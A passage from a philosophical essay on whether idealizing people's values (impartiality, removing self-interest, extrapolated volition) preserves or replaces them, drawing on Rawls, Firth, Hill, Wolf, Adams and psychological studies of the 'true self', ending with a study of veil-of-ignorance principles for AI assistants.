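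A theorist could instead accept that extended preferences differ and combine them into one ranking. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman show that this runs into a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which says that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. They recommend giving up the condition that makes the ranking of two options independent of how people rank any others. A combined ranking might be a good basis for dividing a city's budget, but Anna would have no more reason to call it hers than to call an election result her opinion.

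### One chooser behind the veil

Rawls also asks people to choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. In this imaginary meeting, which he calls the original position, the parties know general facts about human affairs, but a "veil of ignorance" hides the talents, social background and values of the particular people they represent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, one of Rawls's main complaints about classical utilitarianism is that it adopts for a whole society "the principle of choice for one man" and so fails to take the distinction between persons seriously.

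Michael Sandel made this complaint against Rawls in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). If the parties know nothing that sets them apart, and all reason the same way, they have nothing to bargain about and nobody to persuade. Sandel concluded that the veil leaves only one chooser, who can hardly make a contract. Rawls had already acknowledged part of this in *A Theory of Justice*, where he says we can view the choice from the standpoint of one party picked at random, since the same arguments will convince them all.

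The parties are alike, but they are still self-interested. Rawls stipulates that each wants as many "primary goods" as possible, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, and does not care how many the others get. In the formula, each party gives full weight to one person and none to anyone else, without knowing who that person is or what that person's ideals are. Cutting Anna's self-weight, by contrast, made her impartial but left her different from Ben. A theorist can thus remove either self-interest or individuality without removing the other.

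Rawls can reply that the parties are, in effect, trustees for people in society, not people themselves, and that he does not mean their indifference to one another as a picture of human nature. After Anna has thought about what principles they would choose, she still has her cello and her daughter. Sandel's charge is a good reason to doubt that an agreement takes place behind the veil, but it does not show that Anna's values have changed, because nobody has claimed that the party's preferences are hers.

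But Sandel's deeper complaint was that Rawls's theory relies on a picture of the self as separate from all its aims and able to exist without any of them, whereas he thought some attachments help make people who they are. Rawls later denied that his theory needs this picture. The complaint would certainly apply to a theorist who said that the chooser behind the veil is the real Anna and that her love for her daughter is just one of her circumstances.

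Comparing Rawls with Harsanyi also shows that unanimity among identical choosers proves little. Harsanyi's choosers all pick average utility, while Rawls's parties, whose motives he specifies differently, all prefer his own principles of justice to it. Each theorist therefore has to defend the way he set up the choice on grounds other than the agreement it produces.

### Would Firth's ideal observers agree?

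Firth's theory has a problem if two observers who meet all his conditions could react differently to the same act, because their reactions are supposed to determine whether the act is right. Richard Brandt doubted in 1955 that such observers would always agree, though Kawall notes that Brandt embraced the ideal observer approach in his early work.

Firth's conditions leave the observer an otherwise normal human being, and normal human beings differ in temperament and upbringing. An example in Brandt's book *Hopi Ethics* (1954) supports his doubt. He found that many Hopi saw little wrong with children's games that injured captured birds, and he could find no factual disagreement with them about the birds that explained their attitude. Two people who know everything about the birds and have nothing to gain either way might still react differently to the game.

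Taliaferro (2005) reports in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that Thomas Carson developed a version of ideal observer theory in 1984 that allows ideal observers to disagree. Taliaferro himself argued in 1988 that there is no reason to expect them to.

A theorist can make disagreement between ideal observers much less likely by giving them fewer traits that could differ. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, requires an observer who is informed, rational and benevolent but "otherwise minimal", with the least complex psychology that could have these traits. By benevolence he means an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures. This observer has no taste for music or marshes, and its values are much like those in the last row of the table. If Anna and Ben each consulted one, we would expect them to get the same answer, even before we knew anything about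 either of them. That would be a serious objection to anyone who claimed the answer was Anna's own, but it is not an objection to Campbell, because he is offering a theory of moral value.

Firth left love and compassion out of his ideal observer. He was not convinced that they necessarily make someone a better judge, and thought their value to a judge came from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany them. Rawls worried instead that a wholly benevolent observer's benevolence "is at sea" when the people the observer loves want incompatible things. In the tie at 7 points, for example, an observer who cares only about total welfare has no basis for choosing between the orchestra and the reserve, although Anna and Ben each had one before the theorist removed their ideals.

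### Whether difference is the right test

Some differences between the purified Anna and the purified Ben don't show that their values are still their own. An impartial benefactor would buy strings for Anna and binoculars for Ben because he cares about them equally and different things are good for them. So to answer the charge of replacement, a theorist has to show that the purified Anna and Ben would judge the same option differently, not just that he recommends different things for each of them.

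Purified values can differ from person to person without being each person's own. Imagine a programmer who answers the charge of replacement by assigning each purified person an ideal at random. Anna gets chess and Ben gets cathedrals. Their values now differ, and Anna's may even be unique to her, but she has no more claim to them than if she had been left with none.

Whether the purified values depend on the original person seems more relevant. If Anna had loved painting instead of music, cutting her self-weight would have left her with 3 points for a gallery. Removing her ideals would have left her with the same concern for total welfare whatever she had loved, and the programmer's hat would have produced chess in either case. By this test, only the shallow purification preserves something of Anna.

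But a value can be a person's own without depending on her in this way. If Anna and Ben each work out the total of a restaurant bill, they should get the same number, however different their characters are. Anna's answer is still her own because she did the sum. They might also both conclude that a landlord should not raise a tenant's rent to punish him for complaining about the damp. Anna may reach this by thinking about what a fair rule would be, and Ben by remembering the damp. She has no reason to disown the conclusion when she hears that he agrees.

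People can also agree about what to do while their values remain different. Suppose the orchestra would run a free music school that raises the stranger's welfare under option x from 2 to 12. With their self-weights cut and their ideals left in place, Anna now prefers the orchestra by 20 points to 7, and Ben prefers it by 17 to 10. They would vote the same way, so a theorist who looked only at their votes would miss that Ben is still sorry about the marsh and might spend his weekends trying to raise money for it.

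### Convergence and built-in sameness

Anna and Ben could even reach the last row of the table by themselves. Suppose Anna imagines a superb performance that no one hears, not even the players, and decides that nothing good has happened. She concludes that music matters only for what it does for people, and stops adding 3 points for it. Ben imagines a marsh on a planet where nothing can feel, and concludes that wild places matter only for what they do for creatures that can. If each has also come to care about everyone equally, for reasons that he or she finds convincing, they now have the same values.

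This outcome may be unlikely, especially if Broome is right about the variety of goods. But if it happened, a generic agent would not have replaced them. Each would have used standards that he or she already had, and could explain how the new values grew out of the old ones. The values would no longer be unique to Anna, but she could recognize them and would be their author. If a theorist had deleted both ideals, the formula would be the same, but Anna could not say that she recognized the values or was their author.

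We can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the procedure could have ended in disagreement. Anna might have decided that the unheard performance was worth something after all, and nobody could be sure of her answer until she had thought about it. When a theorist specifies that purified people care about total welfare and nothing else, he fixes her answer in advance. Yudkowsky's fallback of starting from a generic human raises the same problem, because the agreement would come from the choice of starting point.

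The difference also affects how strongly the agreement counts as evidence. If Anna and Ben start from very different views and arrive at the same one, their agreement is some reason to think they have noticed something that doesn't depend on their upbringing. The agreement of two purified people whom a theorist has made identical gives no such support. Citing it in favour of impartial values would be the same mistake as that of Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

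Many real procedures would fall between these extremes. If Anna and Ben spent ten years with the same teacher, they might agree because he had good arguments, was charming, or never assigned a book he disliked. Giving them the same facts is not suspicious in itself, since each can weigh the facts by his or her own values, but keeping them in class until they agree is more suspicious.

A follower of Kant would expect some agreement even if nobody built it in, because everyone's reason gives the same moral law. Anna loses nothing of her own when she finds that Ben's reason forbids breaking promises just as hers does. This is plausible for promises and perhaps for rent, but much less so for orchestras and marshes, because a law that everyone can accept may well permit Anna to give her life to one and Ben to give his to the other.

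## Self-respect and the danger of too little self-concern

A critic of purification can accept that Anna becomes a better person when the weight she gives herself falls from 5 to 1, and object only that she becomes less like Anna. Many moralists would agree that she improves. Neera Badhwar's *Altruism Versus Self-Interest* reports that thinkers from Kant to Rawls have typically regarded concern for one's own interests as nonmoral, meaning that people may act on it within limits but earn no moral credit for doing so. John Cottingham's *Ethics of self concern* says that religious teachers and many other moralists treat a person's sense of being special as an obstacle to ethical development, and that adults rather enjoy telling children they are nothing special. On either view, removing too much self-concern would at worst take away something of no moral value. But some people think too little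 of themselves, and several philosophers have argued that this is a moral failing as well as a misfortune.

### Two women who serve too willingly

In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, the philosopher Thomas Hill (1991) describes a woman he calls the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to another city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She does not defer to him in exchange for his deference in other areas. She is happy and takes pride in serving him. Hill suspects that something is morally defective about this, but he recognizes that if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

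Hill's explanation is that she fails to appreciate her equal rights as a person. She may not know she has them, or she may know but value them too little. As Stark (1997) notes in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, Hill considers this a violation of a duty to oneself.

Her willingness does not repair the defect. If she sells a masterpiece for the price of its frame because she thinks it is a copy, she is not being generous to the buyer. Similarly, if she agrees to the move without realizing that she could have objected, she is not being generous to her husband. If she does realize it but thinks her objection hardly matters, her cheerfulness is what we would expect from somebody with a low opinion of her own standing.

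In *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, Hampton (1993) uses the story of a mother she calls Terry to make readers doubt that sacrificing one's interests for others is always admirable. Terry has two sons in nursery school. She was pregnant with twins when one died in the fourth month, and the other has just been born at six months with many medical problems. Hampton worries less about Terry's rights than about what becomes of her, because a person can give so much to her family that she loses track of what she needs and what she would choose to do with her life. The paper's epigraph is from Kierkegaard, who observed that people can lose themselves without noticing, though they are sure to notice the loss of a leg or five dollars.

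Serving willingly doesn't solve this problem either. A woman's service is more clearly her own if she has aims of her own to set aside. If she no longer has any, she may serve without reluctance, and her lack of reluctance is then a sign of how much she has lost.

### Counting as one and counting for nothing

The formula from the orchestra example shows how the Deferential Wife differs from an impartial person. Suppose the move would raise her husband's welfare from 3 to 5 and lower hers from 6 to 1. If she gives his welfare a weight of 1 and her own a weight of 0, moving scores 5 and staying scores 3, so she chooses to move. If she gives both a weight of 1, moving scores 6 and staying scores 9, so she chooses to stay. A theorist who made her impartial would therefore have to increase her concern for herself.

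A theorist who only deletes self-favouring attitudes would do the reverse. Perhaps the wife feels, while wrapping the plates, that her husband might at least have asked her. A rule against self-favouring judgments would exclude this one, though it may be her most accurate thought about the move. Kelly and McGrath's objection to Rawls concerned people who know that others are wronging them, but the rule would be even worse for someone who is only beginning to suspect it.

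Equal weights do not capture everything Hill has in mind. If the new job raised the husband's welfare from 3 to 13, moving would produce the higher total, but he should still ask her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* separates self-care, which promotes a person's interests, from self-respect, which concerns what is proper or dignified. A person can have one without the other. Anna could give up much of her comfort, and even care no more about her own comfort than about Ben's, and still refuse to let a conductor humiliate her.

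Kant's followers can use this distinction to defend the impartial self. Zhao explains in *Self-Respect Is Incomplete Without Respect for Others* that, for Kant, a self-respecting person affirms her own dignity and does not ignore her equal status and rights. An impartial judge who respects everybody must also respect herself, since she is one of the people concerned. This is a good defence of careful purification, but a theorist who counts every attitude in Anna's favour as a bias cannot use it.

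Too little self-respect can also lead a person to wrong others. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett defines practical deference as a disposition to treat certain people's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are. If the Deferential Wife's husband wants her to lie to the neighbours about a boundary, she will treat his wish as a strong reason to lie. And if she thinks wives in general should come second, she will probably give her married daughter bad advice.

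### Whether the deference is her own

Garnett thinks nothing guarantees that a deferential woman's deference comes from outside her real self. If it did, a theorist could remove it and claim to have freed her. To isolate the problem, he stipulates that no threat or shortage of better options makes her defer. Her deference may then express settled ideas about her duties, which she endorses on reflection. She may have acquired them as people generally acquire their values, through education and socialization. He concludes that any theory that locates the self in how a person's attitudes are arranged, or in how she came by them, must allow that deference can belong to her deepest self.

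Some philosophers respond by adding a condition on content, so that a person isn't autonomous if she acts on certain false values, such as a belief in her own inferiority. Garnett objects that this may change the subject from governing oneself to recognizing true values. Both are good, but anyone who claims that self-government requires recognizing true values has to explain why.

His own solution is to separate the choice of a deferential life from the life itself. A woman may choose such a life autonomously, but in living it she lets somebody else's wishes determine what she does. He compares the result to a ghost-written book. This seems right, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to act on her values. The value may be hers, but a helper who acts on it has to find out what her husband wants.

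### What Wolf's saints leave out

A person can also lose too much of herself to morality, even when no one dominates her. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor those she cares about most are moral saints. Her Loving Saint finds his happiness in other people's happiness and gladly gives up his own pleasures. Her Rational Saint still wants ordinary pleasures but gives them up out of duty.

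Both saints spend their time helping the sick and hungry, while others read novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Wolf allows that a saint might be an excellent cellist if playing were the best way to raise money, but he could not encourage the talent for its own sake. A utilitarian can make room for some music because it adds to the general happiness. Wolf replies that the utilitarian would then value music for the happiness it produces, and would be willing to exchange it for anything that produced as much. People who love literature or roses do not usually love them in this way. Purification could leave Anna valuing the cello as a replaceable source of general happiness.

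Wolf thinks morality dominates a life differently from other ambitions that crowd out a person's interests. An Olympic swimmer also has little time for the oboe, but she wants other things and decides that swimming is worth more to her. On Wolf's account, the saint judges his ordinary desires by a higher one, the wish to be as good as possible, so that they are "removed, suppressed, or subsumed". She finds this especially disturbing because it seems to require that he lack, or deny, "an identifiable, personal self".

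Wolf also considers the suspicion that we dislike saints only because they make us uncomfortable about our own faults. She concedes that some of our dislike comes from this and proves nothing. But some of the qualities that saints lack are good ones, and admiring them is not selfish. Wolf assesses these qualities from what she calls the point of view of individual perfection, which concerns what sort of person it would be good to be, whether or not it is in one's interest to be that person. If she is right, Anna has a reason to keep her love of music that is neither moral nor self-interested, and a theorist who sorts Anna's attitudes into only those two categories will overlook it.

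Wolf's argument applies most clearly to a deep purification. If a theorist cuts Anna's self-weight to 1 and leaves her ideals alone, she can still love music for its own sake. But Wolf thinks that in a world with so much need, someone who always promoted the general happiness would have to limit her own interests severely. Anna's interests would count as much as anyone else's, but with so many other people to consider, they would hardly ever determine what she did. Unlike the Deferential Wife, though, she would know that she had given something up.

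### Adams on actual saints

In *Saints*, Robert Adams (1984) replies that Wolf's saints are not much like real ones. He finds it easier to think of St. Francis as eccentric than as lacking in individuality. Gandhi offended people because he was very truthful, which is not the same as being very nice. Saints have often had an unusual capacity for joy, and their charisma led many people to leave everything and follow them. In *What Moral Saints Look Like*, Carbonell (2009) examines the life of a living saint and finds it "not so bad after all".

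Adams blames Wolf's definition for her dull picture of the moral saint. He doubts that the best person must make every action as good as possible, or that taking a nap when she could be examining her conscience would make her imperfect. Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it even before he found that this would help him raise money. He could probably have spent some of those hours on something morally worthier, but nobody thinks him less saintly for it. Adams also distinguishes devotion to others from weighing their good equally with one's own, which he thinks demands less.

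Adams's examples show that intense concern for others need not make people alike, which counts against critics who assume that a purified person must be generic. But they give little support to removing self-concern. According to Adams, saints have typically been "intensely and frankly interested in their own condition", including their own perfection and happiness. They can give without calculating what they will lose because they trust God to provide for them. Someone who lacks that trust and has been stripped of self-concern has neither of the things that sustained the saints. Adams agrees with Wolf that a life of maximal devotion to morality, narrowly understood, would be oppressive. He thinks only God is a suitable object of such devotion, partly because God's interests include beauty and many kinds of human excellence. This allows someone like Bach to be a saint, but it is a religious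 answer, so Wolf's objection still applies to anyone who proposes devotion to morality alone.

### Wishing to count for less

Removing self-interest from people's values when they themselves wish it gone treats some of them very badly, although it looked like the gentlest method. Suppose Ben has a sister, Ruth, whose parents praised her whenever she gave something up for her brothers. She would like to go swimming on Thursdays but is ashamed of wanting to, because the family might need her. She wishes she never wanted an evening to herself. Her husband, Martin, thinks well of himself and has no wish to change.

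Yudkowsky's condition about the people we wish we were removes Ruth's desire to swim as well as Anna's rivalry, since each woman is ashamed of her desire and wishes she didn't have it. Martin loses nothing. The procedure takes the most from Ruth, who had the least self-concern to begin with, because she is conscientious.

Combining people's wishes makes this worse. Suppose Ruth and Martin have ten free hours a week to divide between them. Martin wants all ten, and the improved Ruth wants him to have them. Yudkowsky expected many selfish wishes to cancel out, but Martin's wouldn't, because Ruth's wish doesn't conflict with it. An AI that acted where people agreed would therefore give Martin all ten hours, whereas two egoists would have disagreed and two impartial people might have settled on five hours each.

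### Possible corrections

More information would help if Ruth's wish rests on a mistake. She may believe that Martin's work is much harder than hers, or that her children suffer when she is out for an evening. She may never have heard anyone suggest that she has as much claim to the free time as he does. Hill describes this ignorance, and it resembles Fred's about the boxes.

Information helps less if she already knows she has a claim but gives it little weight. Kay Willis, the founder of Mothers Matter, tried to help mothers take some time each week for their own interests. She found this difficult, partly because many fathers were unsympathetic, but also because many mothers kept feeling guilty when they put their own interests first. These women had presumably heard that they were entitled to an afternoon off. This anecdote can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that a mother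 can know she is entitled to time off and still feel guilty about taking it.

Ruth could also learn where her wish came from. If she saw that her parents praised her for giving way and her brothers for winning, she might be angry, and on Christman's test of origins the wish would no longer count as hers. Or, because her upbringing also gave her the standards by which she now judges it, she might be grateful to her parents for making her unselfish.

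A better test may be to imagine trading places, as Anna could do to check her view of rent control. If Martin wanted one evening a week for swimming and was ashamed of it, Ruth would probably tell him not to be silly. She would then be applying a standard to everybody but herself, and a helper could appeal to that standard to correct her wish. The test fails if Ruth thinks wives should always come second, because she would apply that rule to any wife, and it would exempt Martin.

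For such cases, a theorist could require a minimum level of self-respect. However selfless Ruth wished to be, the procedure would not reduce her self-regard so far that she stopped seeing herself as one person among others, entitled to be asked and to object. This minimum would protect her standing, not her comfort, so it would not interfere with the values of hermits and ascetics.

A rule that Ruth's wishes must count, even if she wishes they didn't, would still be an outside rule, since it would apply whether or not she approves. But a theorist who consults Ruth's wishes already assumes that they matter, and so can hardly object to the rule, though this does not show that Ruth accepts it. The rule is also useful in practice, because if Ruth thinks her objections count for nothing, she will not object if a later step goes wrong, and her approval of each step would tell us very little.

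The floor imposes less on Ruth if it only stops the helper from removing her self-concern. She then keeps her wish to swim and her shame about it, and she can still become more selfless by her own efforts. This is in the spirit of Yudkowsky's caution about acting on distant volitions. The theorist gives Ruth no new value and can accept that she wishes to be more selfless, but he declines to fulfil that wish for her.

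An outside rule that adds self-concern needs the same defence as one that removes it. The Deferential Wife may already have less self-concern than the floor requires, and to raise it the theorist would have to give her a sense of her own standing that she perhaps never had. This may be good for her, and Hill's duty to oneself might justify it. But until she accepts the change, the theorist has no more right to call her new self-respect hers than the doctor with the drug had to call Anna's new selflessness hers.

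### Sacrifice that is fully a person's own

Requiring a minimum of self-concern risks insulting people who give up a great deal and know what they are doing. Suppose Anna abandons the recording to nurse her brother through a long illness. She knows what the recording meant to her, she could have refused, and she would be furious if he told her that nursing was all she was good for. She wants to be moved by her love for him, and on calm reflection she would defend what she did. Her sacrifice is as much her own as anything in her life, and nursing him may become what Williams called a ground project.

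A sacrifice can also be genuine without hurting. Wolf suspects that the Loving Saint, who gives up his fishing trip so easily, never truly loved fishing. That may be a limitation, but it isn't servility, because he can give up the trip gladly without believing he had less right to it than anyone else.

The case is harder if Ruth has had all the corrections. She knows how her parents raised her and believes that her claim to the free hours is as good as Martin's. After much thought, she decides to give him all ten and let him choose how they live. On Garnett's account she has chosen autonomously, though the life she has chosen will be less autonomous than others she could have had. Her friends may regret her decision and keep telling her so. But a theorist who is asked what Ruth values should include the decision in his answer. She counted herself as one among others when she made it, so a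 floor designed to ensure that she does so gives him no reason to overrule her.

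## What people wish to change, and what they take to be the true self

Even if Ruth's considered decision counts among her values, a theorist can't assume that other people would decide as she did, or that they wish to be less selfish at all. Yudkowsky was relying only on an impression when he guessed that most people wish to be better. Psychologists have since asked people what they would change about themselves, which changes would leave somebody the same person, and whether they would keep to a fair rule once it put them at a disadvantage. The psychologists were not testing theories of idealized values, so their questions only partly match a theorist's.

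### Do people wish to be less self-interested?

Many people want to change their personalities. Reynolds (2020) mentions a 2016 study in which 78 per cent wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five" traits that personality psychologists measure, such as extraversion or emotional stability. Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked whether this wish extends to moral character. They had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew these participants well to rate them and say how much they wanted them to change. Both groups wanted less change in morally important traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

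People may think they are already honest and kind enough, but this can be only part of the explanation, because the difference remained when Sun and Goodwin controlled for how people rated on each trait. The friends' and relatives' answers are more surprising, since they would often be the first to benefit if somebody became more compassionate. Perhaps they had become close to people whose character they already liked. Leach and Iyer, who review research on how people see themselves morally, suggest a different reason for people's answers about themselves. Wanting to become more moral means admitting that one could be better, which conflicts with the motives to see oneself as consistent and good.

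These results give little support to the expectation that the wish to be a better person would remove much self-interest. But people may still have a weaker desire to be better, as when someone wants to be much less anxious and also slightly kinder. Compassion and fairness are also poor measures of self-interest, since Anna could become more compassionate towards Ben without wanting her recording any less. Yudkowsky's condition is about what people would wish if they knew more and had thought longer, whereas Sun and Goodwin measured what people wish now.

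Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023) asked people more directly. In two studies with 1,818 participants in all, people described one change that would make them more moral and explained why they wanted to make it. People may rarely think about the change they name when a researcher asks. PsyPost reports a related limitation, that participants described a change they were motivated to make, not necessarily one they were already working on. Fred's hope of hating nobody mattered so much in Yudkowsky's story because it would deepen over the years, which a single questionnaire cannot detect.

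Asking about motives was sensible because a wish to be more moral can itself be self-interested. If Martin wishes he were more generous so that people at work will like him, a helper who made him generous would serve his self-interest while removing some of it. If the helper also removed his concern for being liked, Martin would lose his reason for wanting to be generous.

People may also object to how the change comes about. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and mental traits (*Preferences for psychological enhancements*, 2008). Participants were much more reluctant to enhance a trait if they thought it fundamental to who they are. *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), a summary of the research, gives people's ranking of the 19 traits, from reflexes as the least fundamental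 to empathy and kindness as the most. People who refused a drug most often cited worries about authenticity.

People seem especially wary of a pill that would make them kinder, although some might be happy to become kinder by their own efforts, as Anna did in the version with the hostel. Moral disapproval alone doesn't explain their reluctance, because how morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

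Riis and colleagues also tested advertising slogans. When a slogan presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. This is a reason for caution about relying on consent. A doctor could make Anna more willing to take a drug against selfishness by telling her that it would release the generous person she has been all along. Kant and Berlin would dispute whether she has been that person all along, but Anna would have accepted an answer without hearing an argument for it.

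### Would a morally different Jim still be Jim?

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, investigated which changes people see as a threat to identity. In one study, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. In some versions, he loses one part of his mind as a result of the surgery. Participants rated how much they agreed that the recipient "is still Jim", from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

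| What Jim loses | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognize objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

Participants thought that losing his conscience changed Jim more than losing all his desires. When they explained their answers, 61 per cent of those who read about the lost conscience said, unprompted, that morality is what gives a person his identity. This seems to support identifying Anna with the part of her that judges, though a conscience need not be impartial. Jim's may have told him to look after his own children first, and if so, participants may have counted that as part of what he lost.

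In another study, 209 Americans imagined pills that would each permanently remove one trait and leave the rest of the mind alone. They rated how much the person would have changed, from 0 per cent for "the same person as before" to 100 per cent for "completely different now". The average rating was 61 per cent for removing a moral trait, 52 for other personality traits, 40 for desires and preferences, 39 for memories and 38 for perception.

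The moral traits included bad ones. Participants thought that a pill that took away someone's empathy would change him by 64 per cent, and gave the same figure for a pill that stopped him from being a jerk. Curing a psychopath scored 74 per cent, the highest figure for any moral trait. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, later research by Jesse Prinz and Nichols also found that moral change, for better or worse, disrupts identity more than memory loss does. People therefore think that even moral improvement can alter someone's identity.

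It is less clear what participants meant by their ratings. Strohminger and Nichols wanted to study numerical identity, but participants could also use a slider running from "same" to "completely different" to rate how much somebody's character had changed. Those who gave the cured psychopath 74 per cent probably did not think that the original man had ceased to exist. The cases are also all imaginary, and a woman whose husband really had become kinder might see things differently from somebody reading about Jim online.

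The answers also depend on who gives them. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight in these judgments, and sometimes none. The common tendency to find a person's essence in his morality may therefore reflect what people value in others as much as where the essence is.

### Observers find their own values in the true self

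Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people directly about the "true self" and found them more likely to see it in good behaviour than in bad. If a man used to mistreat members of ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, people tend to say that his true self has emerged. They are less inclined to say so if he changes in the opposite direction.

This is more consistent with the ratings for the pills than it may seem, because someone can think that a cruel man who reforms has changed greatly and has also finally become himself. Dickens's readers readily believe both about Scrooge.

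But what counts as good depends on the observer. In one of the studies, participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but desired other men. Liberals were more likely to say that the desire belonged to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say this about the belief. Each group tended to choose the part it approved of. Both groups should have chosen the belief if people thought that the true self was always the part that judges, as Kant did, or the desire if they thought it was whatever a person feels most spontaneously.

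De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, expected that people with a low opinion of humanity might be an exception to the belief that the true self is good. They gave 280 Americans stories about people who had changed for the better or for the worse, and a questionnaire measuring misanthropy. The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected a reformed character to relapse, but misanthropy made no difference to their judgments about the true self. Even the most misanthropic gave improvements an average of 5.9 and deteriorations 4.1, on a scale from 1 to 9 for how far the character was now being true to his deepest self.

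The phrase "true self" might have prompted these answers, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran a version that did not use it. Another 280 Americans read about an assassin or a robber who decides what would be best and then goes against that decision. In one story, the assassin decides to stay in the profession, but his feeling that killing is wrong leads him to look for other work. In another, he decides to quit, but the money tempts him back. People called the second man weak-willed much more readily than the first, and misanthropes did so as much as everyone else. Earlier research had found that judgments about the true self help to explain this difference.

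De Freitas and colleagues then extended Newman, Bloom and Knobe's design to three more countries, so their study also tests whether the original result holds up. They recruited 133 people in the United States, 266 in Colombia, 170 in Singapore and 143 in Russia. They chose the last three countries because people there tend to describe themselves more in terms of their relationships with others. In every country, participants were more likely to say that the true self had caused a change if the change was morally good than if it was morally bad or unrelated to morality.

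The research covered only four countries, and the participants outside the United States came from universities. In Singapore, the researchers had to exclude 68 of the 170 participants for failing an attention check. In an online debate about this research, *'True self' Journal Club*, a critic objected that many anthropologists find the contrast between "independent" and "interdependent" cultures too vague even to discuss. Strohminger replied there that the belief appears in cultures with radically different ideas of the self, though she granted that more data are needed to determine how robust it is.

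People's judgments about ordinary values follow a similar pattern. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) start from the finding that an observer's moral opinions influence what he thinks another person values and whether he thinks that person is happy. They propose that people make these judgments by assuming that everyone has a true self that is morally good. An observer can therefore mistake his own morals for another person's values without using the phrase "true self", just by trying to say what that person values.

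### How someone extrapolating Anna's values could make the same mistake

A theorist who wants to know what Anna would value after idealization has to decide which of her conflicting attitudes to build on. Suppose he thinks that favouring one's own children is a prejudice humanity will outgrow. Anna loves her daughter, but she also feels a twinge of guilt when she reads about hungry children, and the guilt seems to him deeper than the love. Another theorist, who thinks devotion to family is the best thing about human beings, sees the same guilt as a habit Anna picked up from newspapers. Both are sincere, and each will feel he has discovered something about her.

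This makes it hard to recognize when a theorist is applying an outside rule. If he said he was removing Anna's partial concern because he disapproved of it, others could at least challenge him. But if he sincerely believes that the real Anna is impartial, he will describe the removal as something she wants, and he may find enough stray evidence to convince himself.

Readers of Yudkowsky's story about Fred are exposed to the same influence. The story could instead be about a Fred from a different island, who hopes to become a warrior without pity. His hope would deepen over the years, even after he learned that the island's legendary warriors never existed. He says he is sparing Steve because Steve's family needs him, but this is a rationalization, and he is held back by a tenderness he despises. If the tenderness were weaker, he would reject his decision to spare Steve and be ashamed of having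 hesitated. All four of Yudkowsky's discoveries have a counterpart here, so this Fred's volition ought to include killing Steve. Readers who readily accept the conclusion about the original Fred but balk at this one should suspect that their own opinion of murder influenced their judgment about what Fred wants.

He could reply that he balks because killing Steve would be wrong whatever Fred wants, which is true. But then we should say that the reason for sparing Steve is that murder is wrong, instead of attributing that reason to Fred.

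The evidence doesn't rule out that the observers are right and the true self is good, since people can hold a true belief for poor reasons. But De Freitas and colleagues describe a similar habit in cases where it is much harder to take seriously. When people read about a nation in which some regions have good laws and others have bad ones, they tend to say that the good laws express the nation's true essence. They judge universities, bands and scientific papers in a similar way, yet hardly anyone would conclude that bands are good deep down. And when liberals and conservatives give opposite answers about the same man's true self, at least one group must be wrong, unless "true self" means something different to each.

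A theorist can take precautions against letting his own moral views decide which of Anna's attitudes are central to her. Before looking at her conflict, he could write down what would count as evidence that an attitude is central, such as how long she has had it and what else in her life depends on it. He could also ask somebody with opposite moral views to apply the same list. If they still agree about Anna, that is some evidence that their moral views didn't determine their judgments.

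### Keeping an impartial choice after the veil is lifted

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested whether people stand by a principle they chose behind Rawls's veil once they know their own position. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants in all. Each participant joined a game in which four players harvested trees with help from an AI assistant, and earned a bonus for each tree. The other three players were really computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others.

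Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, either to help the worst-off players or to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out only afterwards.

Those who chose without knowing were more likely to help the worst off. Their odds of doing so were about nine times as high as the other group's in the first study, which had 239 participants, and a little more than twice as high in two larger studies, each with about 890. The effect disappeared in a study that labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their results only as charts. Participants behind the veil in that study still mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice, so people may need to see the principles in words before thinking about fairness changes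 what they choose.

After the round, Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. For some participants, the earlier choice had helped them but would now help somebody else. Among these participants in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that principle even though their new field was a good one, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start.

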